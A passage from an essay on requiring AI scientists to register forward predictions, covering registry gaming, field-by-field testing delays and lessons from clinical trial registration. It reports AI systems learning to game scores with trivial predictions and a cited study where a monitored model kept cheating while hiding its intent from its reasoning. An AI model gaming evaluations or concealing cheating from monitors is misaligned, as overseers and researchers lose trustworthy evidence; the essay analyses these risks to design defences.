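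A public registry would resemble Vaid's shared record in that AI scientists would read it to learn which predictions succeed, and some of those successes might come from gaming. Vaid's results suggest that the timing of corrections matters. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A registry should therefore wait for independent checks before it marks a prediction as successful.

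### A researcher, a company and a trained model

A researcher who games a registry usually wants a publication or a better reputation. Time and money limit how many studies one person can run, and fear of exposure deters cheating. A declaration that no data existed at registration, or the possibility of an audit, may be enough to keep most researchers honest.

A company advertising its model has more money and can try many versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

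A company could game a prediction registry by running many versions of an AI scientist and reporting only the best one's results. Suppose it has 27 versions with no skill, and each makes 100 predictions with an even chance of being right. The best version will typically get about 60 right, which on its own would look like good evidence of skill.

Companies can also benefit from a close relationship with whoever runs the test. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers trained a model partly on such data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example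 to three. A registry should also keep a record for each company, not just each model. Otherwise a company could retire a model with a bad record and start again under a new name.

An AI scientist trained on registry scores could learn to game them without anyone intending it. This kind of training already works for forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model according to how well its forecasts matched real events, and the model's Brier score improved by 27%.

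Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five scoring rules as training rewards. For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. Rewarding the Brier score, where lower is better, improved the model's score on new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of those questions whose answer was "yes", would have scored 0.204, so the trained model had real skill. All five rules reward honesty in theory, but the five trained models differed in how well their probabilities matched actual outcomes.

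*AlphaBet* proves that a model trained on a strictly proper score does best by forecasting honestly, even with an extra reward for correct formatting. This result is reassuring when someone else chooses the questions, as in these studies. But an AI scientist chooses its own, and a proper scoring rule does not stop it from choosing questions that are easy to score well on.

The table compares three predictions that an honest AI scientist could make. The last one uses inside knowledge that the hospital network is about to change how it codes diagnoses.

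| Prediction | AI scientist's probability | Outsiders' probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected gain over outsiders (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the patients will develop dementia | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0 |
| The drug will reduce diagnoses by 10% to 30% | 33% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Recorded diagnoses will rise next January | 99% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

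A system trained to improve its Brier score would learn to make safe predictions and drop the drug hypothesis. Rewarding it for predicting better than outsiders would fix that, but the change in coding would then score about seven times as high as the drug hypothesis. The system would learn to look for facts that outsiders haven't noticed, however trivial, and all its forecasts would still be honest.

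Training on outcomes may also make the system's explanations less reliable. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-supported forecast, so such training can reinforce shortcuts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead a model to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome. A high score would then be weak evidence that the system understood why its prediction came true.

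### Defences against all three at once

Suppose a company trains an AI scientist on registry scores, advertises its best results and sells it to researchers who need publications. The system might learn to cheat without the company telling it to, and the researchers may not know how it chose its predictions. Declarations of honesty would be little use, because both the company and the researchers could sign them truthfully.

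Audits still help, but if the company trains the system on their findings, the system could learn to hide its cheating. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and developers penalised signs of cheating. When the training pressure was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. Auditors should therefore vary their methods and keep some secret from the company.

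The defences most likely to withstand gaming don't depend on anyone's motives. Neither a dishonest researcher nor a trained model can look up data that don't exist yet. Operators can't reveal only their successful predictions if the registry publishes every prediction under the operator's verified name and counts unexplained missing results as failures. If the registry chooses the testers and hides the prediction from them, the operator has much less chance to influence the measurement. A baseline set by outsiders removes the reward for safe predictions.

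These measures would not stop a system from choosing a biased design or predicting trivial changes in hospital records. Someone has to judge, before the result is known, whether a prediction tests an important claim fairly. Experts couldn't review 300,000 entries, but they could draw 50 at random from everything an operator had registered, reject the trivial ones and correct the poor comparisons. If only the sampled predictions counted towards the operator's score, registering many easy predictions would mostly waste the operator's chances to earn credit.

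## Where would the requirement not work, and what could replace it?

The requirement suits some fields much better than others. After experts draw 50 predictions at random from an AI scientist's entries, someone still has to test them. In mathematics there is usually no later result to wait for, while in medicine the result can arrive after the AI system that made the prediction has been retired.

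### How long is the wait in each field?

| Field | Typical wait for a result | What a forward prediction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds, once the proof is in a formal language | Almost nothing |
| Machine learning | Hours | Protection against reporting the best of many runs |
| Cell biology | Weeks | The same protection, but each test costs more and may be ambiguous |
| Materials science | Hours for a simulation, months to make the material | A test of the material itself |
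| Medicine | Years | Strong evidence that may arrive late |
| History, cosmology, rare events | Unpredictable | A test only if new records or observations turn up |

Mathematicians with a formal proof don't need a forward prediction, because a proof checker, a program such as Lean, can test every step. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The agents presumably discarded many failed attempts, but that doesn't weaken the proof, whereas hiding 19 failed analyses would invalidate a significance test.

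Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its authors say. Many proofs are also still written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a contest in which mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. The company's agent Aletheia solved six, using a second AI component to look for flaws in its proofs. That component can make mistakes, but the remedy is to check the proof further rather than to make a prediction.

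The requirement probably suits machine learning best. Experiments often take only hours, and outsiders can rerun them. New data are also easy to produce, because someone can write test questions after the operator has registered a prediction. The main exception is training very large models, which few outsiders can afford to repeat.

Bisht and colleagues explain that a standard simulation in materials science takes hours but gives only an indirect sign of whether a crystal would be stable. A registration therefore has to specify whether the prediction concerns the simulation's output or the behaviour of a real crystal. They also discuss GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. When the results came out, laboratories had independently made 736 of them, about one in 3,000, and most of the others may never be tested.

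*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose a test on cells gives a positive result for 70% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones. One positive result would raise a hypothesis's probability of being true from 10% to about 21%. A positive result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would raise it to 64%. The cell test would need three or four independent positive results in a row to match that.

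Clinical trials take longer still. Among completed trials that began in 2015, the median time from first enrolment to completion was 1.6 years, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*. That figure leaves out any trial still running when the researchers collected the data, so it probably understates the wait. The dementia prediction needs more than four years. An operator could also register a prediction about an earlier outcome, such as patients' scores on a memory test after one year, but a drug might improve those scores without delaying dementia.

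Historians can't rerun the past, but they can predict what undiscovered records will contain. An AI scientist might claim that a grain shortage caused a revolt and predict that merchants' letters in an uncatalogued archive will mention rising prices in the preceding months. Cosmologists can likewise predict what a telescope will find in a part of the sky nobody has surveyed. The historical test is weaker than a forward prediction, because the letters already exist and somebody may have read them. It would work best if an independent archivist controlled access to them. Registration can't help with a theory that has no implications for records anyone might find.

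Forecasts of rare events are easier to test if researchers pool many places. Suppose one model gives a severe flood a 1% chance each year on any given river, and another gives it 2%. Across 300 rivers, the first model predicts three floods a year and the second predicts six. If the second is right, three years of records would have about a 79% chance of ruling out the first at the usual significance threshold. The same test on a single river would take 900 years. Neighbouring rivers often flood together, so the pooled test would take longer than three years.

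### How many hypotheses can a laboratory test?

Suppose a cell-biology laboratory can run ten tests at once, each lasting four weeks. In a 48-week year it can run 120. If it reserves 20 to repeat runs that go wrong, it can test 100 hypotheses a year, or about 33 if each needs three tests. The AI scientist that tested 10,000 hypotheses reported 575 positive findings, and it could produce another batch long before the laboratory finished testing the first.

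Robots increase the number of tests much more than the number of hypotheses. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* But a single question can require many experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robotic laboratories, tested more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The project took six months, according to Research & Development World.

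Robots can't make cells grow faster, and people still have to check their results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American, its paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

Whole AI systems are rarely checked by physical experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, found only nine that completed the full cycle from hypothesis to test and back. Seven relied on a program or other mechanical check to judge the result. Only one, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, had external validation by physical experiment, and it predates today's language models.

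### Which hypotheses should it test first?

With 80% power, a laboratory that tested 100 of the 575 findings, picked at random, would confirm only about 11 true ones. If experts first screened the findings and rejected 80% of the false ones while keeping 95% of the true ones, 76 true and 99 false findings would remain. A laboratory that tested 100 of those would confirm about 35 true findings in its first year.

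A stricter screen might reject 95% of the false findings but also half of the true ones. The laboratory could then test all 65 remaining findings in about eight months and confirm 32, but the screen would have discarded 40 true findings. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues for avoiding such losses, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and discarding one may lose an important discovery. Experts would probably have to do much of the screening, since language models have been poor at rating hypotheses.

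The laboratory should consider how much a hypothesis would matter if true, as well as how likely it is to be true. A 5% chance of a new treatment may deserve a test more than a 60% chance of a trivial correlation. If 20 hypotheses depend on the same assumption, the laboratory should test that assumption first. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) adds that a system should detect when it has settled a question, and when none of the explanations it is considering can be right. The laboratory could also reserve ten places for hypotheses drawn at random from those the experts rejected. If several of them succeeded, that would suggest the experts were rejecting too many good hypotheses.

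Some evidence suggests that AI can help with the choice. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, while the company's AI co-scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the AI system's did. If two of the five drugs work, dividing the five at random would put both on the AI system's list 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that it chooses better than an expert.

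*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 800 experiments on finding interventions that change cells. An agent that saw the results of earlier rounds made 53.4% more discoveries than one that relied only on what it had learned in training. Such an agent changes its hypotheses as it goes, so the registry would need a new entry for each revision and would have to keep the old entry on record as a failure.

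Predictions that one laboratory can't afford to test might still be useful to another. *Publishing Test-Ready Hypotheses When Experiments Are Out of Reach* (Abegg, 2026) proposes that researchers without laboratories publish a single falsifiable claim along with an experiment that others could run. A registry could list its untested predictions in the same way.

### Would registration discourage exploration?

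Many discoveries begin with something nobody predicted. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Bisht et al. recount that his colleagues were hostile for years, but he eventually won a Nobel Prize for discovering quasicrystals. A rule that counted only successful predictions as science would have excluded his first observation.

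The usual reply is that exploratory work only needs to be labelled as exploratory. Shechtman could have reported the pattern as an unplanned observation, then registered a prediction that other laboratories would see it in the same alloy. AI agents could do the same. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed short pieces of DNA to bind to particular targets. When tests showed that the designs also bound to other molecules, the agents switched to different families of structures. They could have made that change freely and registered a prediction only for the final designs.

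The reply works less well for ideas whose value takes decades to appear. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that no near-term test can identify every valuable concept, and that human science copes partly because many researchers follow their curiosity in different directions. A label lets such work continue, but if funders pay only for successful predictions, researchers will choose questions with quick, measurable answers.

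AI may already be narrowing the range of topics that scientists study. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI adoption reduced the range of topics by 4.6%. Scoring AI scientists on forward predictions could narrow the range further.

Medical editors had a similar worry in 2005, when their journals were about to start refusing unregistered trials. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) said that requiring registration of trials meant to explore the biology of a disease might slow innovation, so it let each editor decide whether to accept such trials unregistered. A second *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported that researchers had embraced registration despite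 fears that it would be burdensome and stifle competition. The editors then extended the rule to preliminary trials that began enrolling in July 2008 or later.

This experience is fairly reassuring about the burden of registration but less informative about exploration, because a registry contains no record of the trials that researchers decided not to run. The objection is therefore stronger against rewarding only successful predictions than against registration itself. Funders could reduce the danger by setting aside part of their budget for work that makes no prediction.

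### What the other checks catch

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs and code | Invented results, undisclosed analyses, mistakes in the code | Deleted runs, and flukes in the data |
| Independent replication | Flukes, p-hacking and much fabrication | Biases that the new study copies |
| Many analyses of the same data | Results that depend on one choice of method | Flukes and biases in the data themselves |
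| Prediction markets | Claims that informed people find implausible | False claims that sound plausible, and surprising truths |
| Forward predictions | Results found by searching old data | Biased designs, and questions with no new data |

Reviewers can use logs and code immediately to catch flaws that don't show in a finished paper. But researchers rarely keep good records of what AI contributed. The UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source offices at the University of California, reviewed 547 environmental-science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which decisions it had influenced.

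Independent replication gives the strongest evidence, but it is slow. *Reproducibility* describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer biology papers and completed 50 in eight years. The effects were 85% smaller on average than in the original papers. None of the original studies had a protocol detailed enough for others to repeat the work. A forward prediction is easier to test because the operator has to register the procedure and code in advance.

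If an operator had 100 agents analyse the same data and published every report, readers could see how much the answer depends on the method. But in the dementia example, all 100 reports could be wrong if the records didn't show which patients were healthier to begin with.

Prediction markets are more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding what to believe. Suppose traders could judge AI findings as accurately as people forecast replications in SCORE, and were right about 76% of true findings and 76% of false ones. Of the 575 findings, they would back 61 true ones and 119 false ones, so 34% of the findings they backed would be true, compared with 72% of those that passed one forward test. The market would also eventually need a test to settle the bets.

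Where new data are unlikely, as in much of history, the best substitute is probably a complete log together with many published analyses. In laboratory science, these easier checks should come first, so that the laboratory doesn't use one of its 100 yearly tests on a finding that results from a coding error.

### Who could make operators comply?

Medical journals were able to make trial registration normal because researchers wanted to publish in them. In September 2004 the 11 member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that they would consider a new trial only if researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and registrations rose sharply that year.

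Many of the early entries were poor. De Angelis and colleagues complained that some companies had written "investigational drug" where the name of the drug should have been. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that 24% of the 2,670 studies that industry registered in those months left the primary outcome blank. Software could reject blank fields, but it would have more trouble with vague entries.

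Compliance was still incomplete two decades later. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies* found that 53% of a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024 were registered on time. An earlier study had estimated 21% for trials published from 2005 to 2017. *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years* found that 17% of 434 trial papers from 2024 gave no registration number. Of 100 trials that did have one, 23 were registered late.

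Researchers turned away by one journal can usually go to another. Blanco, Loder and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Improper Clinical Trial Registration*, followed 176 improperly registered trials submitted to *The BMJ* from 2019 to 2021. Journals eventually published 155 of them (88%), 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE rule. Asking researchers whether they had complied didn't help much either. Of the 72 with improperly registered trials who answered *The BMJ*'s question, 60 wrongly said they had registered in time.

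Legal penalties work only if someone applies them. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of completion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reported that the agency had issued only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* reported that sponsors had accrued more than $5 billion in fines, but that the authorities had rarely acted.

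Wicks and Clissold think missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible explain most of the missing trial results, though the head of the FDA accused companies of suppressing bad ones. If Wicks and Clissold are right, a registry for AI predictions could avoid many of these gaps by having the tester's software post each result automatically. It could also refuse new entries from any operator with overdue results. That would be a stronger threat to an AI scientist that registers predictions every day than to a company that runs one trial every few years.

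Journals would have less power over AI companies than over academics, because a company can announce a discovery on its own website. Funders could withhold money from university teams, but many companies don't need grants. The owners of data and laboratories may have more influence. A hospital network could refuse to release its 2030 records to anyone who hadn't registered a prediction by 2027, and a company that runs robotic experiments for remote customers could ask for the prediction's registration number before starting. But these owners would need a reason to turn away paying customers, and regulators or insurers might have to provide it.

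As of early December 2026, no journal, funder or registry appears to require researchers to register AI-generated hypotheses. Current rules focus on disclosure. A draft global standard from the International Science Council (2026) would ask researchers to report what they used AI for and how it may have influenced their results, with less detail for minor uses. Researchers could meet that standard after finishing the work, without registering anything beforehand.

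Existing medical rules cover some AI-generated hypotheses. If researchers assigned patients to take the blood-pressure drug or an alternative, ICMJE journals would expect them to register the trial, even if an AI had suggested it. But Laine and colleagues exempted purely observational studies, in which researchers don't decide who gets the treatment. An AI scientist that searched hospital records for a link between the drug and dementia could therefore report what it found without registering anything.
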